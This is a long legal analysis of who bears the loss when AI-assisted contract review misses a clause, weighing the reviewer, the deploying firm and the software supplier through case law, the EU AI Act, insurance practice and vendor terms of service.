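England does not require a contract reviewer to be a lawyer. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property and court documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Drafting a deed or a contract to sell land can count as a reserved activity, but reviewing an ordinary commercial contract does not. An unregulated company can therefore sell contract reviews by staff with no legal qualification, as long as it does not call them solicitors.

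That company would still owe its clients reasonable care. But the solicitors' regulator could not discipline its staff, and the rules that require law firms to carry insurance would not apply to it. Its advice would also generally lack legal advice privilege, which lets a client keep a lawyer's advice from the other side in litigation.

US states are stricter. Each defines the practice of law for itself, and most include paid advice to someone else on the legal effect of a contract. An unlicensed person who gives such advice may be breaking the law. A paralegal can still sort clauses if a lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it, and a company's own contract managers can read contracts for their employer.

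A law licence doesn't prove that its holder is doing legal work, either. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer in North Carolina sorted documents for a lawsuit into categories that other people had chosen. He claimed overtime pay, which US federal law does not guarantee to people practising law. The Second Circuit let the claim go ahead because, on his account, he used no legal judgement and did work that a machine could have done. The case was about wages and depended on North Carolina's definition of legal practice, but a lawyer who only clicks "confirm" beside a list of labels is doing much the same job.

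A qualified reviewer needs the licence that local law requires and enough experience with that kind of contract to say what a clause does. The reviewer must also be able to open the rest of the contract and change a label. The payroll company's finance employee, who confirmed the monthly fee, was qualified to check the amount but not to advise on the renewal.

### Clauses that the lawyer never saw

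In the payroll example, the lawyer read and understood every clause in the review queue. They never judged Schedule 3, so it seems odd to say that they judged it badly.

But the lawyer did make an earlier judgement, to rely on the flags. The taskforce says oversight may require a professional to "identify and address the risk of errors", and a lawyer can do that without seeing each error. They can test the tool on similar contracts, read some of the unflagged clauses, or ask why none of the flagged clauses gives an end date. If they do none of these things, they have accepted a risk on the client's behalf, probably without telling the client.

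A lawyer can also agree with a client to limit the work. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), a woman had already agreed a divorce settlement and hired a solicitor only to put it into a form the court would accept. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitor had no duty to advise her whether the settlement was a good one. Model Rule 1.2(c) similarly lets US lawyers limit their work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent.

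The client has to understand the limit, though. A client who reads "We use AI to help identify key clauses" won't learn from it that a person will read only 60 clauses out of 1,000. A clearer letter would state that nobody will read the others, roughly how often the tool misses a clause, and what a full reading would cost. Some clients would accept the limited review for a low-value contract, while others would pay for the full reading, which the lawyer would then have to do.

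### Whether lawyers still have to read everything

If software becomes good enough, it may be unreasonable to expect a lawyer to read the whole contract. A lawyer who does so instead of using the software might even be negligent.

The classic authority for this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the US east coast. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners at the time did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

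English law usually accepts what a responsible body of professionals would do, but that acceptance also has limits. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), lawyers in Hong Kong followed the normal local practice of handing over a lender's money in return for a promise from the other side's solicitor, who then disappeared with the money. The Privy Council found them negligent because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it.

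The taskforce accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent if a reasonable professional of "comparable rank/specialism" would have used it. Its examples are a radiologist who does not use an affordable and highly effective system for detecting tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to check a huge number of similar transactions for fraud, and a solicitor in England's Business and Property Courts who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. According to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, not using AI could likewise be negligent in principle.

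The solicitor in this example only has to advise the client to consider a tool. The example also concerns litigation in courts whose rules on disclosing documents already encourage parties to consider such software. It doesn't follow that a lawyer reviewing one 40-page contract must use a model.

Better accuracy alone may not create a duty to use AI either. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that a reasonable professional may not have to use or follow a tool that beats human experts in tests, because the professional may not know enough about how it will perform in the case at hand. A&O Shearman also asks whether the choice between suitable tools should be left to the professional. These are good reasons for courts to move slowly, but they weaken as tools improve and lawyers learn more about how the tools perform.

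*The T.J. Hooper* also gives no support to a lawyer who uses the software and stops reading the contract. Hand required the tug owners to add a precaution, and a crew with a radio still had to watch the weather. By the same reasoning, a lawyer may have to run the software as well as read the contract, because the software could find a clause that a tired reader misses.

A better argument for reading less comes from a later decision by the same judge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Hand suggested that a defendant should take a precaution when

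$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose reading the rest of the payroll contract takes two hours at $500 an hour, and would certainly reveal any missed renewal term. If the client stands to lose $240,000, the reading is worth $1,000 as long as the chance of such a loss is above about 0.4%. If a contract could cost the client only $2,000, the same reading would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50%. English courts consider similar factors without treating them as a formula.

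A lawyer may reasonably leave parts of a low-value contract unread, but this is hard to justify for a contract that costs $100,000 a month.

### The payroll contract

Suppose the payroll client hired a law firm to review the contract and advise on how it could end, and one of its lawyers checked only the clauses labelled "termination" without telling the client that nobody on the legal side would read the rest. The client would have a strong claim. A lawyer who advises on how a contract ends needs to know when it ends, and neither the breach clause nor the insolvency clause gave a date. Searching the document for "renew" would have found the sentence in Schedule 3 in a few seconds.

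If the client would otherwise have moved to the cheaper provider, its damages would be about $240,000. The firm might argue that this amount should be reduced because the client's own finance employee had read the sentence. That argument has some force, but the employee's job was to confirm the amount, and the client had hired lawyers to advise on how the contract ended.

The claim would be much weaker if the client had asked only about its rights after a breach. It could also fail if the client had sent 3,000 small contracts and agreed in writing that the firm would read only the flagged clauses and a sample of the others, using a tool the firm had properly tested. If the firm had been careful and the tool still missed a renewal term, the client would bear the loss.

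A junior lawyer is also harder to blame if they received only the review queue and did not know that the routing rule sent any clause labelled "payment" straight to finance. The junior could still have asked for the end date, but whoever wrote the rule decided that no lawyer would see Schedule 3.

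## The view that the firm or company running the review answers

On this view, the deploying organisation should pay for the loss in the payroll example, because it decided which clauses the finance employee and the lawyer would each see. Neither of them wrote the rule that kept Schedule 3 out of the lawyer's queue.

### Decisions the reviewer does not make

The organisation chooses the categories, the routing rule and the threshold before a reviewer opens the first contract.

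In the invented set of 1,000 clauses used earlier, the model flagged 60 clauses and found 40 of the 50 that dealt with termination. Suppose a lower threshold would find 47 of them but flag 300 clauses. At two minutes a clause, the reviewer's work would grow from two hours to ten. If the reviewer costs $500 an hour, the organisation would pay $4,000 more to find seven more clauses. That might be worth the money for a few large contracts but not for small ones. The reviewer doesn't choose the threshold and may not know that there was a choice.

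The organisation also controls how much time the reviewer has for each clause. In 30 seconds, a reviewer can confirm that a clause mentions termination, but can't follow its references to three other clauses and a schedule.

A bad routing rule also does more damage than a reviewer who misreads a clause in one contract. If 20 of a company's 400 supplier contracts put the renewal term in the fees schedule, the rule can cause the review to miss all 20 renewal dates. Each reviewer might handle one or two of those contracts and not notice the problem. Only someone who can compare results across the whole set is likely to spot the pattern, and that person usually works for the deploying organisation.

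The organisation can also insure against the loss and bargain with the supplier, and it keeps much of the money the software saves. A senior lawyer can refuse to sign off a review that leaves most of the contract unread, but a junior who works through hundreds of clauses a day has much less power to do so.

### Why blame falls on the reviewer

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can shield an automated system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives.

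One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had left a recurring filter problem unsolved for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A contract reviewer working from a queue of flagged clauses has a similar problem, because the queue doesn't show how many clauses the model missed.

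Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a bad handover can only be the pilot's failure. A law firm can create the same effect with a policy that "a lawyer must verify all output". Any missed clause then counts as the lawyer's failure to verify, even if the firm gave the lawyer only the clauses the AI had flagged.

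Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. She also describes a case much like a missed clause, in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks it helped that the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries. Missed clauses also come to light slowly, and reviewers can't see them either, so reviewers might escape blame too. But a reviewing lawyer has often signed a report vouching for the contract review, whereas the technicians had not signed one telling the patient that the dose was correct.

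In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight, and found two flaws. People are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so the oversight doesn't work as intended. The policies then make a poor algorithm seem safe to use, and move responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it.

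Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use. He adds that human oversight policies would let leaders avoid responsibility even if the oversight were reliable.

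Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public approval. A private firm could instead ask its clients to approve its method, after showing them how many missed clauses its reviewers caught in a test.

For a task that needs little discretion, though, Green would rely mainly on a trustworthy algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Finding the governing law clause is probably such a task, but advising a client whether to let a contract renew needs more discretion.

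Green's argument is weaker for commercial contracts than for policing or welfare. A company can choose its law firm, negotiate how the review is done and sue if the work is careless, whereas the man in Detroit had no say in which software the police used. Green says, though, that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

### What the law requires of firms and managers

American professional rules already place duties on the lawyers who run a firm. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers*, which follows the ABA's Model Rule 5.1, requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has "measures giving reasonable assurance" that its lawyers obey the rules of conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer obeys them.

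These duties include tracking deadlines. According to Cognella's *A Lawyer’s Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates*, the ABA recommends internal policies that identify the dates by which the firm must act in pending matters. Such policies would cover a notice deadline that falls during a review, but might not cover one that falls two years later, when the firm no longer has a pending matter for that client. The firm and the client should therefore agree on who will track the later deadline.

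Model Rule 5.3 gives lawyers similar duties when they use help from nonlawyers. The comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* extend these duties to outside services, such as a company that builds a document database or stores client files online. How much the lawyer must do depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the type of work and the protection of client information. If the client picks the provider, the lawyer should ordinarily agree with the client on which of them will monitor it.

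The rule refers to a "person", which doesn't fit software well, but the ABA's ethics committee has applied these duties to generative AI. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists supervision among the opinion's main themes. The committee told managers to set clear policies on using these tools and told supervisors to ensure that staff follow those policies. A manager who buys a tool, writes a routing rule and never tests either would struggle to show reasonable efforts.

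Under the two rules, a manager or supervisor is responsible for another person's misconduct only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act. Most states discipline individual lawyers rather than firms, so the manager who wrote the firm's rule may face discipline while the firm does not.

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code for firms requires them to have effective systems and controls, competent staff and an effective system for supervising client work. A firm also remains accountable for work it carries out through contractors. The regulator can therefore act against a firm for a badly designed review without proving that the reviewer was careless.

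A client who wants compensation can take a similar approach. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee was at fault, which could be hard to prove if the reviewers were careful. But the client's contract is usually with the firm, and English law normally implies a promise by the firm to use reasonable care and skill. The client can argue that the service as a whole fell short because nobody with legal training saw Schedule 3. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports a similar point about AI-generated statements, where the negligence may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system.

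### Air Canada's chatbot

An organisation can't avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party. Air Canada tried to in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

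Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

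A client that pays for a list of termination clauses could likewise argue that it shouldn't have to reread the contract to check that the list is complete.

The case is weak authority, however: the tribunal handles small claims, and its decision does not bind English or American courts. An employee represented Air Canada, and Daly (2024), in *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada*, part of an email discussion among legal academics, notes that the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent parties. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, whereas a law firm or review company would produce its terms. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) says the result in another case would depend partly on what the customer was told and whether relying on that was reasonable.

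A false statement is also different from a gap. The words "no renewal term found" in a report are close to the chatbot's statement, but an empty spreadsheet cell under "renewal" is harder to call a statement, unless the organisation told the client that the spreadsheet was complete.

### Law firms, review companies and in-house teams

If a law firm runs the review, the client normally claims against the firm, and the firm's insurer pays a valid claim up to the policy limit. The client may receive about the same amount whether the reviewer or the routing rule was at fault, but a reviewer who was at fault could lose their job or face discipline.

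A company that outsources review to a specialist provider depends more on its contract with that provider. Suppose the provider charges $30,000 to sort 3,000 contracts and caps its liability at that fee. If the provider misses the payroll renewal and the customer loses $240,000, the customer recovers at most $30,000. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may allow a court to reject a cap in the provider's standard terms as unreasonable, but a business customer that negotiated a low price for a limited service can't count on that. The customer would do better to ask for a higher cap before signing.

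The contract can also say how well the review must perform. If the provider promises to find 95% of renewal terms and finds only 80% in a fair test, it has broken its promise even if its staff were careful. If it finds 96%, a customer whose renewal term was among the 4% it missed may have no claim under that promise.

An in-house team has no outside client, so the company bears the loss. Blomfield, a solicitor, describes a hypothetical case in which a corporate legal team asks an AI platform about contractual risk before a deal. The platform wrongly concludes that the company does not need a regulator's approval. No lawyer checks the answer, and the deal goes ahead. He expects courts to treat unchecked AI output in commercial decisions as the company's own, and to give little weight to human review if the reviewer approved the output under time pressure or could not challenge it.

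That would help an outsider who relied on the company's answer and lost money, but not the company, which cannot sue itself. The company could in theory sue the employee, but few employees could pay $240,000, and a manager who set an impossible pace would not want to explain it in court.

Accountability therefore has to come from inside the company, usually from the general counsel or the board. Professional rules still apply to the lawyers in charge. The notes in *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, Vermont's version of the rule, quote the ABA's explanation that the duty to put proper measures in place covers managing lawyers in corporate and government legal departments. But a regulator may never hear about a missed renewal, and the company may find it easier to reprimand the reviewer than to change the routing rule. Elish's warning applies especially here, because no court will examine who really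 had control.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties almost certainly do not apply to ordinary clause sorting, because they cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, including employment, credit and the justice system, and none of its entries covers commercial contract review.

The closest entry covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover a law firm sorting its client's supplier contracts, though it might cover an arbitrator who used the same software to interpret a disputed contract.

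Employment contracts need more care, because the employment entry could apply if an employer designed a system to help choose which workers to dismiss. A tool that finds the notice clause in each contract does a very different job.

Even then, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The Act's introductory recitals give sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of such a task. The exemption does not cover a system that profiles people, which a tool that scored individual workers probably would. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

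Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it properly, and to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation deploying the system to appoint overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For Annex III systems, they now start on 2 December 2027.

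A firm can still use Article 26 as a guide. It makes the organisation responsible for choosing and equipping the reviewer, and a reviewer without the authority to open the rest of the contract would not meet its standard.

### What malpractice insurers report

Bolivar, in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, describes a survey by EPIC, a US insurance broker, of claims executives at 13 insurers. Together, these insurers cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American firms. Seven of the 13 reported that AI-related claims had increased over the past year. They also reported claims of more than $100 million, and linked many of the largest losses to complex transactions, where one error can be very expensive.

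These figures don't show that AI caused the $100 million losses. Conflicts of interest remained the leading cause of claims. The article doesn't give the number of AI claims or how many involved contracts, so the increase could be from one claim to two. EPIC sells insurance to law firms, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the risk. Still, the survey gives firms a good reason to test a contract review system before using it on a large deal.

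Insurance protects the client only if the policy covers the mistake. English law firms must carry at least £2 million or £3 million of cover for each claim, depending on the type of firm. Their regulator sets minimum terms for this cover, which limit what an insurer may exclude and do not allow an exclusion for negligent legal work done with AI. Cover above the compulsory amount can have different terms.

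American firms have less protection. Most states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and insurers have more freedom to write exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which cover risks such as injuries to visitors and often exclude professional services already, so they should not affect a lawyer's malpractice cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which includes malpractice cover. Law firms should therefore check their policy wording at every renewal, as should unregulated review companies, whose policies have no compulsory minimum terms.

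### Would reviewers become careless?

If the organisation always pays, a reviewer may have less reason to read closely. The General Motors filings lend this objection some support, because several people at four organisations had the papers and each could assume that someone else had matched the filing numbers to the right loan.

But organisations have long paid for their employees' mistakes, and employees still have reasons to be careful. They can lose their jobs, and lawyers can lose their licences. English courts can also hold an employed professional personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held a surveyor liable for a negligent valuation he had signed for a firm whose owner later went bankrupt. American lawyers generally remain liable for their own malpractice even when their firm is liable too.

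Personal liability also does little good when the reviewer can't see the error. The lawyer in the payroll example could have read every clause in the queue twice and still not found Schedule 3. The organisation could have sent the schedule to a lawyer by changing one line of the routing rule. The fact that the organisation pays the client is no reason to excuse a reviewer who receives a clause and misreads it.

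The organisation might still pay for a missed clause, dismiss the reviewer and leave the rule unchanged. Its insurer has a reason to object, since the same rule will probably lead to another claim.

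## The view that the software supplier should share the loss

On this view, a supplier that sells software to find renewal terms should bear part of the loss when the software misses one, because a law firm can change its own routing rule but can't repair the model that produces the labels. The supplier would not bear the whole loss, because the customer still decides how to use the software.

### What the supplier knows and can fix

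A firm that reviews a few dozen contracts a month might discover one missed renewal term in a year. It couldn't tell whether the tool was unreliable or the firm had been unlucky, but the supplier can look at results from all its customers. Spellbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, allow the company to monitor customers' inputs to its contract-review software and the resulting outputs to find quality problems.

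The supplier can also fix a problem for all its customers at once. Spellbook's software, which runs partly on Anthropic's model Claude, handles 530,000 contract reviews a month, according to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. A change that prevented one missed clause in every 1,000 reviews would prevent 530 a month, which no customer could achieve by reading more carefully. Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and a common argument for liability is that it gives that party a reason to act.

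Suppliers also sell these tools as a way to read less. Spellbook's *Draft and review 10x faster with AI* invites lawyers to "feel confident" that every agreement is defensible and enforceable. Anthropic describes a cut from ten hours of lawyer time to one, and a newer Spellbook product that moves agreements through a company "before anyone opens them". A customer can't save nine hours out of ten and still read everything as closely as before. According to a National Law Review article that uses contract-review software as an example, a customer may reasonably ask why it should bear the full risk of errors in the feature it is paying for.

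Finally, the supplier can spread the cost. If 1,000 customers each pay $60,000 a year, adding $240 to each bill would cover one $240,000 loss.

### Why suppliers resist

No supplier can promise that a language model will find a particular clause. A tool with 95% recall misses one clause in 20 even when it works as well as the supplier claimed, so a missed clause doesn't show the tool was defective.

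Customers also control much of what goes wrong. They may upload a bad scan, leave out a schedule, or choose a threshold that gives their reviewers less to read. In the payroll example, the label "payment" was correct, and the customer's own rule sent the clause to finance. The supplier would have a good defence there, unless it had sold the tool as giving each clause every label it needs.

The supplier's other main argument is about its fee. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, vendors say open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with their fees, particularly when the damage appears long after delivery. Suppose a customer pays $60,000 a year to sort 400 contracts, the tool misses four renewal terms, and each miss has a 5% chance of causing a $240,000 loss. The expected loss is $48,000, or 80% of the fee. A supplier that had to cover it would raise prices for everyone,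 including customers whose contracts are worth $2,000 each. The supplier also doesn't know what each contract is worth or whether a lawyer will read the rest of it. A customer that expects the supplier to pay may read less of its contracts.

These are good reasons not to make the supplier pay in full for every missed clause, but less convincing reasons for it to promise nothing about how many clauses the tool will miss. A supplier can measure the tool's recall even though it can't predict which clauses the tool will miss, and can charge more to customers who want more protection.

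### What the standard terms provide

Spellbook's terms, updated on 17 November 2026, list classification, routing and reminders among the platform's "Automated Functions", so they cover the kind of failure in the payroll example. The customer accepts the platform "as is", with no warranty that its content will be accurate or relevant. The customer is "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising the automated functions, and must review the results and keep its own independent procedures and records. Spellbook disclaims all liability for anything a customer does, or fails to do, in reliance on these functions. That disclaimer would clearly apply to a client that lets a deadline pass because no reminder arrived.

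Every customer must now also have a qualified lawyer check the output "when appropriate". Under Spellbook's *Terms of Service* (2024), a similar duty applied only to customers who were not lawyers and had no lawyer supervising them. At that time, the company described its product mainly as help with drafting and reviewing contracts in Microsoft Word. The software can now sort and route contracts without anyone prompting it.

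LegalOn, another supplier of contract-review software, says in its shorter *Disclaimer* that it does not guarantee that information in its applications is correct, complete or up to date, and it directs users to a lawyer for advice on a specific problem. This wording covers missed clauses as well as wrong labels, because a list with a missing renewal term is incomplete.

Spellbook does promise to provide its services in a professional manner and to meet any specifications agreed in the customer's order. A customer that gets an accuracy figure into the order has a definite standard to enforce. Without one, it would have to show that the work was unprofessional, which one missed clause is unlikely to prove.

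The terms also cap each side's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the error. There are exceptions for data security, confidentiality and indemnities, but none for missed clauses. A customer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1.2 million on an unwanted renewal would therefore recover at most 5% of its loss. The table compares this cap with one of five years' fees, using the losses from the payroll example:

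| Loss | Most the customer recovers with a $60,000 cap | Most it recovers with a $300,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200,000 | 5% | 25% |
| $600,000 | 10% | 50% |
| $240,000 | 25% | 100% |

The customer may get even less. The cap applies to all claims together, so $60,000 spread over 20 missed renewals would be $3,000 each. A customer that pays monthly would have paid only $5,000 if the error happened after one month. Spellbook also excludes "consequential" losses, and could argue that these include the renewal fees, which the customer owes to a different company.

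A law firm could end up paying Spellbook if the firm's client sues Spellbook directly and alleges that no lawyer checked the output. The firm has agreed to indemnify Spellbook against claims that involve a breach of the firm's duties as a customer, and the cap doesn't apply to that indemnity. Spellbook also gives the firm an uncapped indemnity for claims that arise from Spellbook's gross negligence, but that means something much worse than an ordinary mistake.

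Caps like this are normal in the software industry. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford Law School, uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. The gap was much wider for warranties. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of the general software contracts. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample or how many were for legal tools, so the exact percentages may not hold for contract review. But they suggest that AI contracts differ from other software contracts mainly in how little the supplier promises about performance.

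Larger, negotiated deals don't seem to have filled the gap. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) examined more than 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely addressed AI specifically. These were publicly filed agreements, which tend to be large deals involving listed companies, so they are weak evidence about ordinary subscriptions. An agreement can also cover AI without mentioning it, for instance through a general warranty that the software will work as described.

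If English law governs the agreement, a court may not enforce the cap. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000, but the courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a much larger organisation with £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price because two experienced businesses with similar bargaining power had negotiated the deal. A law firm's position would probably be closer to Watford's, since a court would expect the firm to understand a liability clause. American courts usually enforce caps between businesses, although many states make an exception for gross negligence.

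### Why claims outside the contract are hard

A customer can't avoid Spellbook's cap by suing in negligence, because the cap covers negligence too. A negligence claim is more useful to somebody who never signed the terms, such as the law firm's client.

That client's first difficulty is that it has lost only money. If a careless crane operator drops a load on a factory, the owner can sue for the damage even without a contract between them, but usually can't sue for lost orders if the load only blocks the road. Lawyers call the lost orders "pure economic loss", and courts restrict claims for it because a single mistake can cost a huge number of people money.

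The main English exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's reference about another company. The House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who relies on it. The agency still lost, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A supplier would argue that its own disclaimer of accuracy has the same effect, and that it never took on responsibility to a client it had not met. The UK taskforce left open the possibility that makers of specialised tools owe a duty where the tools' errors are hard to detect, but a client would have to persuade a court to apply that duty to purely financial loss.

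Many American states have a similar rule. Illinois, for example, makes an exception for negligent misstatements by businesses that supply information to guide other people's transactions. The client would need to convince the court that a list of labelled clauses is information of this kind and not just a feature of a software product.

The law firm could compensate its client and then try to recover some of the money from the supplier. In England, however, a firm can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the client for the same damage, so the firm would face the same argument about whether the supplier owed the client a duty. Recovering money from the model developer would be harder still. Spellbook tells customers that it does not control the accuracy of other companies' models, and it extends its liability limits to its suppliers, which could include the developer.

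The claimant would then have to prove that the file contained the clause, that the model missed it, and that the customer's threshold or routing rule was not the real cause. It would also have to show that a careful supplier would have avoided the error, which is difficult because a carefully made model also misses clauses. A known weakness that the supplier had neither fixed nor disclosed, such as a failure to read schedules, would be better evidence of carelessness.

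The records of a review may be gone before the client discovers an error. Spellbook deletes the copies it uses for monitoring quality within 90 days, and it normally forbids model developers to keep customer data once they have returned the output. These rules protect confidential contracts, but a client may not discover a missed renewal term for a year or more. Spellbook does keep users' review history for as long as their work reasonably requires, which might help. Rerunning the contract would show little about the original error if the supplier had changed the model since the review.

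### Two EU directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used online, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive would not cover the payroll client's loss. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company can't. It compensates them for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes data they use for professional purposes and property they use only for work. According to its recitals, pure economic loss alone should not trigger liability. A sole trader who signed the payroll contract in their own name would therefore also fail. The company or the sole trader could still sue under a member state's ordinary law of contract or negligence, which the directive leaves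 in place.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have been more relevant. Companies could have used it as well as individuals. In some cases it would have let a court presume that the defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, which could include a missing label. But the claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the system was not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

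In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A customer in the EU therefore has to rely on its contract and national law.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

One American lawsuit concerns whether the developer of a chatbot is responsible for bad legal help. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance dispute with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America and gave up her right to sue over it. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. According to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and, the insurer alleges, used ChatGPT to help write at least 44 court filings, one of which cited a case that doesn't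 exist.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). It accuses the company of interfering with the settlement agreement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

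In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words, not a "person" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026), and that responsibility lies with users who misuse the chatbot (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). Nippon Life replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026 (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026).

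The case differs from a dispute over a misrouted clause. Nippon Life was not the user, and it does not claim that the software overlooked something in a document. It has to prove that OpenAI interfered with the settlement intentionally, whereas a supplier whose software misses a clause has at most been careless. Dela Torre was acting without a lawyer, while a contract-review tool usually gives its results to a lawyer or to a company that can hire one.

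The licensing claim could matter more to suppliers. Nippon Life relies on a broad Illinois definition of legal practice that includes "all advice to clients" on matters connected with the law. If the court applied this to a chatbot, a supplier whose software tells businesses without lawyers what their contracts mean would have reason to worry. Sorting clauses for a supervising lawyer is much closer to a paralegal's work. Even a win for OpenAI might settle little, because Nippon Life relied on a law written for unlicensed individuals and not, as Kalish points out, on the 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services.

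### Terms that would shift some of the risk

Courts resolve most AI disputes with familiar principles of contract law, according to Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*. A customer that wants the supplier to share the loss should therefore get the supplier to agree before anything goes wrong. Morgan Lewis suggests assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The supplier would be responsible for making sure the product meets its specification, and the customer would be responsible for its own data, changes and decisions.

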